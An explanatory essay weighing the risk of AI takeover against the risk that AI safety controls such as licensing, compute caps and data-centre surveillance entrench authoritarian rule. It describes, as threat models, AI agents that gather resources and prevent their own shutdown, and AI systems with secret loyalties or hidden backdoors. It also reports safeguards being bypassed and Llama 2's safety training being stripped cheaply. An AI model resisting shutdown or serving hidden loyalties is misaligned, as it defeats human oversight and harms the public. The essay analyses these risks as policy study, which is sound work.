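# Weighing the risk of AI takeover against the risk that safety controls entrench authoritarian rule

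## Why might preventing one AI catastrophe make another more likely?

Many proposals for making advanced AI safe would give governments new powers to license developers, ration computer chips and inspect data centres. Advocates want those powers to stop AI systems from killing or overpowering humanity. Critics fear that a government or a small group could use the same powers to hold power permanently and without challenge. The two sides disagree about facts, such as how hard AI systems are to control and how much policing it would take to limit them. They also disagree about how to weigh the two risks when nobody can say with confidence how likely either disaster is.

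### The two catastrophes

A misalignment catastrophe happens if AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend kill humanity or permanently take control from it. For example, companies might let AI agents run factories and power grids when training has left the agents with a habit of gathering resources, and by the time anyone tries to switch the agents off, they can prevent it. The worry is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A system that could plan better than any general staff and design better chips than any engineer would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it excels at only one task.

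Under entrenched control, which some writers call authoritarian lock-in, people remain in charge, but a person, small group or government holds power that others can no longer check or remove. Past dictators depended on soldiers and clerks, who could desert or refuse an order. A ruler whose AI systems did that work would not depend on their obedience.

Discussions of AI takeover and entrenched authoritarian rule use two terms from the study of risk. A tail risk is an extreme possible outcome, usually very bad and less likely than not. For example, few homes burn down in any year, but most owners insure against fire. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $50. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) gives the example of human extinction. If humanity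 lasted another million years, that might mean 100 trillion future lives. A decision with a one-in-a-million chance of ending the species this century would then carry an expected loss of 100 million lives, although people ordinarily ignore odds that small.

### What strong controls involve

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, uses the term "capability restraint" for deliberately slowing, halting or steering the development of more capable AI for the sake of safety. Some restraint doesn't require government. A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to do safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". But this gives the company only as much extra time as its lead allows, and other developers keep going in the meantime.

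Restraint that covers everyone is harder to achieve, as a small model of his illustrates. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither side rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too, but one that expects its rival to hold back will probably prefer to hold back as well, because rushing would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk. Both outcomes are stable, so which one occurs depends heavily on whether each side can see what the other is doing.

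This is why people are interested in strong AI controls, which are binding limits on who may build or run advanced AI, backed by enough monitoring and force to ensure compliance. There are three kinds, and most real proposals combine them.

- Licensing forbids people to develop advanced AI, or to buy the chips for it, without official permission.
- Limits on compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI, cap how much anyone may have or concentrate it in a few approved places.
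- Surveillance for enforcement, from factory inspections to the monitoring of individual researchers, is there to catch those who evade the other two.

Compute attracts regulators because it is expensive and bulky. Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that an H100, one of the specialised chips that AI companies buy, costs about $40,000. In *Introducing Plan A*, he describes data centres the size of small cities that use whole power plants' worth of electricity.

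In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability but leave people free to use today's safe applications. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about misalignment. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher argues that the treaty must be global because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people worldwide.

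The other proposal, Plan A, would slow development without stopping it. In the scenario that sets out the plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Alexander's summary of the rules, chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and either government could eventually shut the chips down remotely. The planners estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

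A more general argument for surveillance starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* restates it as three premises, with the caveat that Bostrom would not commit to this version. The premises are that the knowledge needed to cause a global catastrophe is available, that the means are too, and that at least some people want to cause one. The conclusion that governments should consider watching everyone in real time requires a fourth premise, that such surveillance is the best way to lower the risk, and people can accept the first three but reject this one.

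### The argument from two options

People who argue for slowing AI often describe a choice between two options. Society can continue at the present pace and accept a large risk of catastrophe, or it can slow down and greatly reduce that risk, with a delay in AI's benefits that hardly matters on a cosmic scale.

On those terms, delay is easy to justify. In Huemer's million-year future, a ten-year delay uses up one part in 100,000 of the time available. If all years count equally, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 100,000. People who take misalignment seriously expect a larger reduction than that. Thomas Larsen, who worked on Plan A, called the present course a "really scary status quo" in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026), and he wants development to take perhaps a decade where it might otherwise take a year. Some of the companies are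 sympathetic. In an essay quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

That argument depends heavily on the phrase "on a cosmic scale", though. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley point out that arguments from the long-run future call for reducing existential risk even when that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They conclude that democratic governments cannot base policy on such arguments, and rest their own case for preventing catastrophes on ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

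Delaying superintelligence could harm people alive now. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year. If safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a ten-year delay might lead to several hundred million deaths. Carlsmith reports a 2026 analysis by Bostrom that counts only the interests of people now living. It finds that once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe, people now living should want a pause of roughly a few years at most. This holds even if the starting risk from superintelligence is 99%, because the result depends on how fast the risk falls with each year of waiting.

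Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and is more open to delay. He sets the yearly risk of existential catastrophes unrelated to AI, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, at 0.1%. He estimates that even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both that risk and ordinary death, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers misalignment risk enough. The threshold is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks this seems easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

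The argument still supports a more modest conclusion, that several years of delay look worthwhile, though an indefinite halt would need further justification. But his calculation assumes an idealised slowdown that binds everybody, ends when it should and has no side effects beyond the delay itself, and no government can offer such a slowdown.

### A catastrophe on the other side of the ledger

A writer who posts as dsj on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with a large AI safety readership, objects at this point. The forum's *AI risk skepticism* index lists the post, *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, and dates it to 23 September 2025. The writer is only partly a sceptic, accepting that misalignment risk is real but rejecting the near-certainty with which some people predict disaster.

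dsj argues that the harm from slowing down AI depends on the method. Strict control of the world's compute would give great power to whoever ran it, because enforcement would have to be severe and compute would be among the most valuable resources on Earth. Officials with that much power might use it to make their rule permanent, and the danger is greater when democratic institutions are already weakening. A permanent tyranny could involve so much suffering and so little liberty that it would be worse than having no future at all. Slowing down this way therefore carries its own risk of catastrophe, which the two-option argument leaves out. A control that lowers the chance of one disaster by ten percentage points but raises the chance of an equally bad one by twelve makes things worse overall.

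The objection is stronger for harsher controls. dsj accepts some export restrictions and some rules requiring chip sellers to verify their customers, but is alarmed by regimes that would extend to everyone's computing, because chips, unlike uranium, have many ordinary uses. The post suggests that such controls probably add more risk than they remove. This is a judgement, since the post gives no probability for either risk. Even if it is wrong, controls could still reduce one risk while increasing the other.

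Officials can already get a leading AI model taken offline within days using a narrow legal tool. In June 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 and withdrew it within three days. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, traces the withdrawal to a private letter from the US Commerce Department that restricted foreign access, apparently after someone found a way around the model's safeguards. The model came back once Anthropic had promised more protections, as Alexander recounts, so the episode fell far short of entrenched control.

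Advocates can answer part of this well, because control can also become entrenched without safety controls. Alexander argues that if misaligned AI doesn't take over, an unrestrained race will probably end with one company winning and its government absorbing it, fighting it or sharing the gains. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, has two endings, one of which is a global dictatorship. Plan A tries to avoid both endings by letting ten or more companies in several countries reach roughly the same level together. Critics therefore can't treat a world without controls as the safe baseline. But Alexander acknowledges that the plan could go wrong in the way dsj fears if a less idealistic government adopted the parts that concentrate power, such as a ban on new models that anyone may download and run, and dropped the parts that spread it.

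### What is the plan if restraint turns out to be necessary?

In a March 2026 essay, Carlsmith shifts the burden of proof to people who oppose restraining AI development. He thinks that in some realistic scenarios, developers won't have enough time for safety research unless something slows them down, and humanity dies or loses control if nothing does. People can consistently oppose restraint if they deny that any such scenario is realistic. If they accept that some are and still oppose restraint, he sums up their position for those cases as "our plan is to die".

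This applies at least in part to dsj, who accepts that the risk is real and recommends muddling through by fixing problems as they appear. That works if the early failures are small enough to learn from, but not in the case Carlsmith has in mind, where the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover.

But a critic can accept all of this and still oppose a particular control. A policy that would save humanity in some scenarios may ruin it in others, and the critic may think the harmful scenarios are more likely or worse. Carlsmith concedes this in a footnote. In the body of the essay, his most salient worry about restraint doing net harm is that it could concentrate power, chiefly if it meant a single centralised project or one dominant military power. He is much less troubled by domestic regulation, because a regulator doesn't have to build the technology it oversees, just as an agency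 can certify aircraft without building any. The challenge therefore shows that critics can't oppose restraint as if inaction carried no risk, but it doesn't settle which forms of restraint are worth their dangers.

A critic could meet the challenge by preparing for restraint without imposing it yet, or in Carlsmith's phrase, by building the brakes. Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly propose in *Radical Optionality* to avoid overregulation in the short term while building up the government's capacity to act. Thousands of AI company employees have also asked Washington to back work on tools for pacing AI development, according to *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon article critical of a pause. But waiting is risky because governments may no longer be able to restrain AI when they decide to, a possibility that MIRI researchers examine in *The Closing Window* (2026).

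Effective safety controls also give power to whoever runs them. Anyone judging a particular control needs to know how it would concentrate power, because capturing a licensing office is very different from capturing a single worldwide AI project. They also need to estimate whether the resulting authoritarian rule could last, how bad it would be compared with extinction or a world run by AI systems, and how likely each catastrophe is with and without the control. Since those probabilities will be rough and contested, they also have to decide whether to compare options by expected value or by some other rule.

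## How could AI safety measures put power in few hands?

AI safety measures range from making developers publish a safety plan to having one country police every data centre on Earth. Who gains power, and who could stop them abusing it, depends on the measure. In general, measures that can do more against a reckless developer leave fewer outsiders able to resist whoever runs them.

### Published safety plans and audits

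The mildest measures require developers to disclose what they are doing. A company publishes a safety framework, which is a plan for testing its models and acting on the results, and outside auditors check whether the company follows it. Officials and the public gain information, and a regulator may gain the right to fine the company, but nobody outside the company gains the power to stop a training run. A vindictive government could still fine a company it disliked, but the company could challenge the fine in court and continue developing in the meantime.

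American law in late 2026 is at roughly this level. Under California's SB 53, in force since January, large developers must publish frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes a little further and is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

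Congress remains at an impasse, and the closest thing to a national rule is a voluntary commitment that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. They agreed to maintain internal controls, give oversight staff enough authority, accept outside assessment and have an independent board committee review progress. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026). He said the companies are "going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026).

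None of these rules requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model, and none limits how many chips a company may own. The executive branch has other legal tools, as the Commerce Department's letter about Claude Fable 5 showed. But current law is still far from strong AI controls, and critics who fear entrenched control are mostly objecting to proposals.

### Licences to train or release a model

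Licensing adds a government veto over training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes how this veto could grow out of milder rules. Developers would first have to notify the government before a very large training run. Later they would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually regulators would approve or refuse each run in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Before a model's release, officials could also review independent test results and demand further tests or safeguards.

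Belfield would apply these rules only above a computing threshold. When he was writing in 2024, governments were setting that threshold at about 10²⁶ operations and expected to raise it over time. Only a few companies could then train on that scale, and they did so once or twice a year. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the United States should require similar approvals and that they would be constitutional. One regulator it uses as a model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves the manufacture of copies.

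A corrupt licensing office could approve the president's friends without scrutiny and stall their rivals, or withhold approval until a developer made its model more favorable to the government. But, like the aircraft regulator in Carlsmith's comparison, it would own none of the technology it oversaw. In the arrangement he has in mind, companies go on competing and keep their methods secret from one another, and each submits its safety case to a body that doesn't compete with them. There can still be several developers, just as there are several aircraft makers and many drug companies. Carlsmith accepts that the power to halt or allow AI development might be worrying in itself, but he replies that governments already have such power over other technologies.

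The best-known argument that licensing would be far more dangerous than this is *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). It responded to a draft of the EU's AI Act and to a white paper on regulating the most capable models, which was written by a group that included many people with connections to OpenAI and Google. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, even a pen, is harmless, so a regulator who insisted on safe models would have to keep the public away from the models themselves and allow only restricted services, such as ChatGPT.

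Employees of a few companies would still have full access. They could retrain the models, study their inner workings and use them to build better ones, so their advantage would keep growing. If AI became extremely powerful, Howard expected everyone who cared about money or power to try to steal the models, join the companies that owned them or get onto the licensing board. He thought that board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI instead, require disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and support open models so that many people could help with defence.

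Developers now run models as agents during testing and in their own research, so use begins well before release. This weakens Howard's argument that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Duball, the plaintiffs argue that the incident's autonomous nature is not a sufficient defence.

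Howard's worry about unequal access has held up better, although licences would be only part of the cause. Belfield expected the largest training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, which shuts out universities and start-ups whether or not they need a licence. Open models spread access more widely, but they also let anyone remove the safeguards. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Howard's remedy is also aimed at human misuse, where defenders can outnumber attackers. If developers can't yet make a system follow anyone's intentions, distributing copies means more systems that might go wrong.

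### State control of compute

Controlling chips gives a government more power over a company than licensing does, because the government can take away the hardware the company needs. In Belfield's scheme, only developers that submit to oversight could accumulate the chips needed for the largest training runs. Auditors would receive anonymised usage reports from the biggest data centres, and inspectors might eventually check the chips for tampering. An international agency would certify each country's rules, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. A government could use the same powers against a newspaper's cloud provider or an opposition party's data centre if the law were loose enough.

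Sastry and colleagues support compute controls, but they share dsj's concern about giving a central authority power over such a valuable resource, since control over computing is now fairly widely distributed. Companies might capture that authority for their own ends. The researchers also note that centralised power has historically suppressed dissent, entrenched inequality and led to bad economic decisions. An intruder might also take over a remote kill switch, and a central record of who is computing what would attract thieves.

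Sastry and colleagues would guard against concentrated power mainly by keeping controls on AI chips narrow, and would add legal checks such as judicial review. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. At early 2024 prices, buying 10²⁶ operations from a cloud provider would have cost at least $100 million. Controls on that scale could leave personal computers alone, which is a good answer to critics who expect officials to police them. But a government that controlled only those data-centre chips could still control most advanced AI, because advanced AI depends on them.

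Narrow controls also become less effective with time. As algorithms and hardware improve, developers need fewer and cheaper chips to reach a given level of ability, so officials will be tempted to extend the controls to smaller machines. Sastry and colleagues recommend against this. They accept that many risky capabilities will eventually fall outside the controls, and want society to build defences before then. Advocates who expect a single uncontrolled superintelligence to be fatal would find that hard to accept. They would need the controls to keep expanding, which would give more power to the people who run them.

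Compute controls shift power between countries as well. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Gomes reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI computing clusters and China about 15%. Most other countries can't train leading models, so they depend on models that anyone may download or on services run from abroad. Gomes expects that if governments restricted downloads without offering an alternative, dependence on a few foreign providers would deepen and some use would move out of regulators' sight. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. People who lost access to AI because of a foreign government's restrictions would have no vote in that country's elections.

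### A single project

Carlsmith's separation of regulator from developer works within a country because the regulator isn't competing with the companies. Between rival states, no regulator is neutral in that way. If American developers asked an international agency to approve their next system, the agency's staff would need to see the methods behind the safety case to judge it, and some of those staff would come from China or might secretly work for it. American officials would expect the methods to leak and help a secret Chinese project, which would shorten the delay that the agreement was supposed to provide. Chinese officials would have the same fears about American staff.

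Governments could avoid this by sharing all their methods, but the leading country would give up its lead. They could ban further development, with no way to approve any of it, but Carlsmith thinks this would be a mistake because safety researchers need advanced systems to study and any ban may eventually break down. Or they could build advanced AI together. Carlsmith leaves room for other solutions, such as AI-assisted verification, but he sees a lot of momentum towards either a single dominant enforcer or a single project, in which the people who decide what is safe also own the AI.

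Belfield supports a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the largest models at highly secure sites. He thinks it could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a giant project run by a single technology company or nation.

In an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar consider what would happen if the United States merged its projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, or shut down all but the leading one. Their best guess is that this is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though they stress that they could easily be wrong.

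A single leading Western project would concentrate power partly because fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project could also keep its best systems to itself, since it would have no competitor to keep up with. It would probably work very closely with the White House, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. A well-designed project could limit this concentration, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But those limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and Davidson and Hadshar had not seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them.

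They find the safety benefits harder to assess. Merging the American projects would reduce racing among them, although regulation might achieve much of the same reduction, and companies sometimes compete to look safer. Pooling their chips might also lengthen America's lead over China, giving the merged project more time to slow down at the critical moment. But China could respond by merging its own projects, stealing more aggressively or blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project could afford better protection, but it would be a more attractive target, and attacks might start earlier.

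A commenter objected that the analysis had left out an important part of takeover risk. The commenter argued that each additional AGI project adds another chance of producing a misaligned system, even if none of the projects is racing, and that a misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one can prevent, because destroying or coercing people is easier than protecting them. If each project had an independent 5% chance of causing disaster, the overall risk would be about 14% with three projects and about 26% with six. The commenter made a similar point about theft. If spies had a 50% chance of robbing a single project, but a 33% chance at each of three projects when they divided their efforts, the chance of at least one theft would be about 70%.

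Those who replied questioned whether one bad project would decide the outcome. More projects would also mean more attempts at alignment, and a responsible developer might find a method others could copy, or produce evidence of danger that persuaded everyone to slow down. A misaligned system might also do less harm if powerful aligned systems already existed than if it were the only powerful system. The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable methods to their competitors, and thought regulations strict enough to work would amount to centralisation anyway. After further discussion, the defender of multiple projects grew more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than six, but still preferred two to one.

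The added risk in the urn argument is real, but its size depends on whether the draws are independent. If all the developers use similar methods that fail for the same reasons, a second project adds little danger. If the draws are independent, going from one project to two raises the risk from 5% to 9.75%. The second project would then be worth having only if it lowered the chance of an equally bad entrenched regime by more than 4.75 percentage points. Davidson and Hadshar did not do this calculation. They suspected that power concentration was the bigger concern, but they also put the chance of a misalignment catastrophe below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept everything they say about power concentration and still want one project.

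They are more confident that either arrangement would be far better done well than done badly. A central body could, for instance, approve major training runs at several companies without owning any models, which would bring back the separation that Carlsmith values.

Some commenters suggested a single global project, which would remove the race between the United States and China. Others pointed out that governments might spy on it and put more effort into their own secret projects. The world would then have both a powerful central institution and a race.

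### One state limiting everyone else

A government might also restrain AI abroad by force or the threat of it. Carlsmith describes a spectrum of international arrangements, from agreements that every country joins freely to limits that one country imposes on the rest. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a strategy that falls between the two, in which a coalition of democracies would use rewards and penalties to bring other countries into a common system. Towards the coercive end, the enforcer might use cyberattacks or missiles against data centres it considered dangerous.

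To do this reliably against a great power, the enforcing state would need overwhelming military superiority, and it might need advanced AI to achieve it. No foreign government could then check it. The only remaining protection would be its own constitution, which its leaders might find easier to ignore once they had no one abroad to fear. People in other countries would have no legal protection. Carlsmith's worry about a dominant military power applies even when that power is a democracy or a coalition of democracies.

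Carlsmith describes one proposal that would keep power divided instead of relying on a single enforcer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2025 that rival countries might restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's leading AI projects. Carlsmith thinks this arrangement looks dangerously unstable, partly because it would fail once a country learned to defend itself against sabotage.

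Safety limits could also concentrate power if democracies impose them only on themselves. Authoritarian countries that don't restrict their own developers may then overtake them and eventually achieve the dominance that critics fear. Carlsmith thinks safety advocates have been too reluctant to acknowledge this trade-off. The trade-off is a reason to prefer agreements that bind both sides over restraint by democracies alone, but those are also the agreements that most lack a neutral referee.

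### Does alignment help rulers?

Safety research could strengthen rulers even without new laws. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or operators intend. A dictator who replaced soldiers and clerks with AI would need that reliability, since a system that might ignore orders would be no improvement over the people it replaced. On this argument, misalignment is one obstacle to entrenched control, and alignment researchers are removing it.

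A small group could also gain power without soldiers. Howard warned that if people got their information through a secret model, whoever controlled it could shape their beliefs and censor at will. Davidson and Hadshar worry about secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve everyone but favours its developers or a small group. It might give subtly slanted advice or contain a hidden backdoor. Conspirators could rely on such a system only if they had already made it reliably obey them.

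One reply is that misaligned AI wouldn't protect anyone's freedom. An impatient ruler might deploy an unreliable system anyway, and the population would face a misalignment catastrophe instead of a dictatorship. Another is that alignment doesn't determine whose intentions a system follows or which orders it refuses. Developers could train systems to refuse to help with a coup, and researchers who get better at finding hidden goals may also get better at finding hidden loyalties. Davidson and Hadshar consider work against secret loyalties worthwhile regardless of how many projects there are.

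But trained refusals offer little protection if the person planning the coup also controls the training. A single project is more vulnerable to this than a group of competing companies, which have a commercial reason to show customers that their systems aren't secretly working for someone else. The argument is therefore a better reason to keep control of training dispersed than to stop alignment research.

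It also assumes that someone will be able to control superintelligence. Carlsmith suggests that some safety advocates dismiss the risk of permanent authoritarianism because they doubt this, but he is sceptical that their doubt makes the risk safe to ignore.

### How often do governments abuse emergency powers?

Critics of strong controls need to show that officials would gain power and give some reason to expect them to abuse it. No government has yet run a full system of AI controls, so emergency powers are probably the closest comparison. They also let a government do things it normally can't to prevent a disaster, and about nine in ten constitutions provide for them.

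*Autocratization by Decree* (2020), a study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If 4 in 100 democracies would otherwise have eroded over some period, that relative increase would imply 7 in 100 under an emergency. Erosion here means a decline in democratic qualities, which can fall far short of dictatorship. Cause and effect are also difficult to separate, since wars and unrest can damage a democracy with or without an emergency declaration, and a leader who already intends to weaken democracy has a reason to declare an emergency.

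Another study, *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 emergency declarations and identified 115 of them, or about 13%, as unlawful under the country's own rules. A lawful declaration can still harm democracy, particularly where the constitution gives the executive a great deal of freedom, so the 13% doesn't measure how often emergency powers do damage.

The pandemic allowed a more direct comparison because so many governments faced a similar threat at once. In the spring of 2020, 99 of them declared states of emergency. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) studied the first wave and found that many governments used it as a pretext to restrict the media. Political incentives largely explained which governments used emergency provisions, much as they had before the pandemic. Their book *State of Emergency* adds that only about half of the governments with emergency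 provisions declared an emergency during the pandemic. Many governments used executive decrees as a substitute, so some of those that declared no emergency may have taken similar powers by decree.

Temporary powers can also outlast the crisis that prompted them. The United States passed the Patriot Act weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two. One of these was Section 215, which the National Security Agency used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk until Congress ended the practice in 2015. Section 215 lapsed in March 2020, more than 14 years after it was first due to expire.

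This record supports the critics' claim that abuse is a serious possibility, but it gives much less support to the claim that strong AI controls would probably end in permanent tyranny. Emergency powers often cover detention, assembly and the press, whereas a licensing office would deal with a few companies. But emergencies are supposed to end, and AI controls might have to last for decades.

Outcomes also depend on who can refuse a leader's demands. The Recursive, an online business magazine, contrasts El Salvador with South Korea. President Nayib Bukele's government declared an emergency over gang violence in March 2022 and has extended it repeatedly. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the legislature rejected it and the courts later ruled it an abuse of power. The legislature's vote worked partly because the troops then withdrew. A president using AI systems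 in place of soldiers might not have faced that limit.

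## How much surveillance would enforcement need?

The harm officials could do with AI controls depends partly on how far the controls reach into ordinary life. A government enforcing a limit on AI development might monitor the factories that make the chips, the data centres that house them, the computing work people do there, and the research that makes algorithms more efficient. Each is harder to monitor than the one before. Leading chip factories are few and hard to hide, while a researcher can have a useful idea anywhere and email it to a colleague.

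### Factories and data centres

Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design advanced AI chips, and only a few manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan, can produce them. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander expects that the American and Chinese governments could easily control the supply of new chips by telling these companies to sell only to licensed customers and sending auditors to check. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists compute among the most promising things to monitor, partly because developers can't build leading systems without it.

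Data centres are more numerous, but the largest ones are easy to find because of their size and power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of confirming where the chips are. Inspectors could start visiting sites immediately, as long as the owners let them in, or the chips could carry technology that confirms their location remotely. Chips sold before the rules began are harder to trace, since officials would have to follow old customer records and probably miss some.

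At this level, inspectors learn who owns the chips and where they are, but not what anyone asks an AI system. That is enough to enforce a cap on how many chips a company may own, but not a ban on training more capable models, because the same chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next.

### Why chips are harder to police than uranium

Supporters of an AI treaty often point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Uranium suits inspection because the dangerous kind is physically different from the ordinary kind. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235. Most power stations use fuel with 3–5%, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. An inspector can measure the percentage in a sample, and hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry needs uranium.

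The forum writer dsj argues that officials who want to prevent forbidden uses of chips have to watch the users, because chips also have many ordinary uses and nothing about a chip shows which kind its owner is using it for.

This is less of a problem for personal computers than it sounds, at least for now. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Even a government couldn't enlist that many in secret. If production of consumer devices were heading for twice its current level, Plan A would consider capping it with tradable permits or redesigning the chips so that they couldn't train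 AI. At current growth rates, that point would come in the mid-2030s. The 5–10% estimate depends on today's algorithms and would shrink as they improved.

dsj's point is much stronger inside data centres, because inspectors there do need some view of the work, but they might not need to read all of it. Engineers are developing devices that tap the connections between chips, sensors that record power use, and systems that re-run a sample of past computations to check that the results match. Random sampling reduces the checking required. If inspectors check one computation in every 1,000, someone who runs 5,000 forbidden ones has a better than 99% chance of being caught, and training a large model takes far more computations than that.

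The tools for verifying AI workloads aren't ready. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers who were still building them in August. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David [in Somerville], 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The tools would allow the data centres to reopen. So in the near term, governments may have to choose between a cruder ban that requires little surveillance and a more permissive system that requires a good deal of it.

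Systems that run outside data centres would be harder to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to any detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, since few armed forces would let a rival examine their devices.

### How quickly could a smaller project catch up?

The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a limit on chips stops being useful. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

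Suppose the leading developers pause, but a secret project with a tenth of their compute carries on. The project catches up once the compute needed to match them has fallen to a tenth. That takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, halvings, which is about 27 months at 8 months per halving. A project with 1% of their compute needs about 6.6 halvings, or 53 months. In general, the delay is the halving time multiplied by log₂(1/*s*), where *s* is the project's compute as a fraction of the leading developers' compute.

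More recent estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress range from about the same to far faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known figures that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The 7½-month figure comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. But that figure is for the cost of running models, and the 8-month figure is for training them, so the two don't really confirm each other.

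Anson Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, has since raised it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, his best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. This includes gains from the later stages of training, which earlier estimates largely left out. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and mentions a criticism that one of his papers may have overstated the growth rate by as much as nine times.

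MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, a yearly improvement of 16 to 60 times, based on the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability. A reader on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, objected that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without them, the reader expected a figure close to the older ones. That would matter less to someone enforcing a pause, who needs to know how little compute a follower could use to match the leader, even if the leader had been wasteful.

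| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Catch-up with 10% of the compute | Catch-up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 estimate used by Carlsmith | 2.8× | 27 months (17–47) | 53 months (33–93) |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 25 months | 50 months |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2×–50×) | 12 months (7–40) | 24 months (14–80) |
| MIRI | 16×–60× | 7–10 months | 13–20 months |

Progress may have sped up further since these estimates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures from OpenAI on how well its models predict unseen text from the company's own code. The models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This speed-up can't go straight into the table, because developers can also reduce the error by using more compute, but it is a reason to be wary of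 a rate based on models from before 2024.

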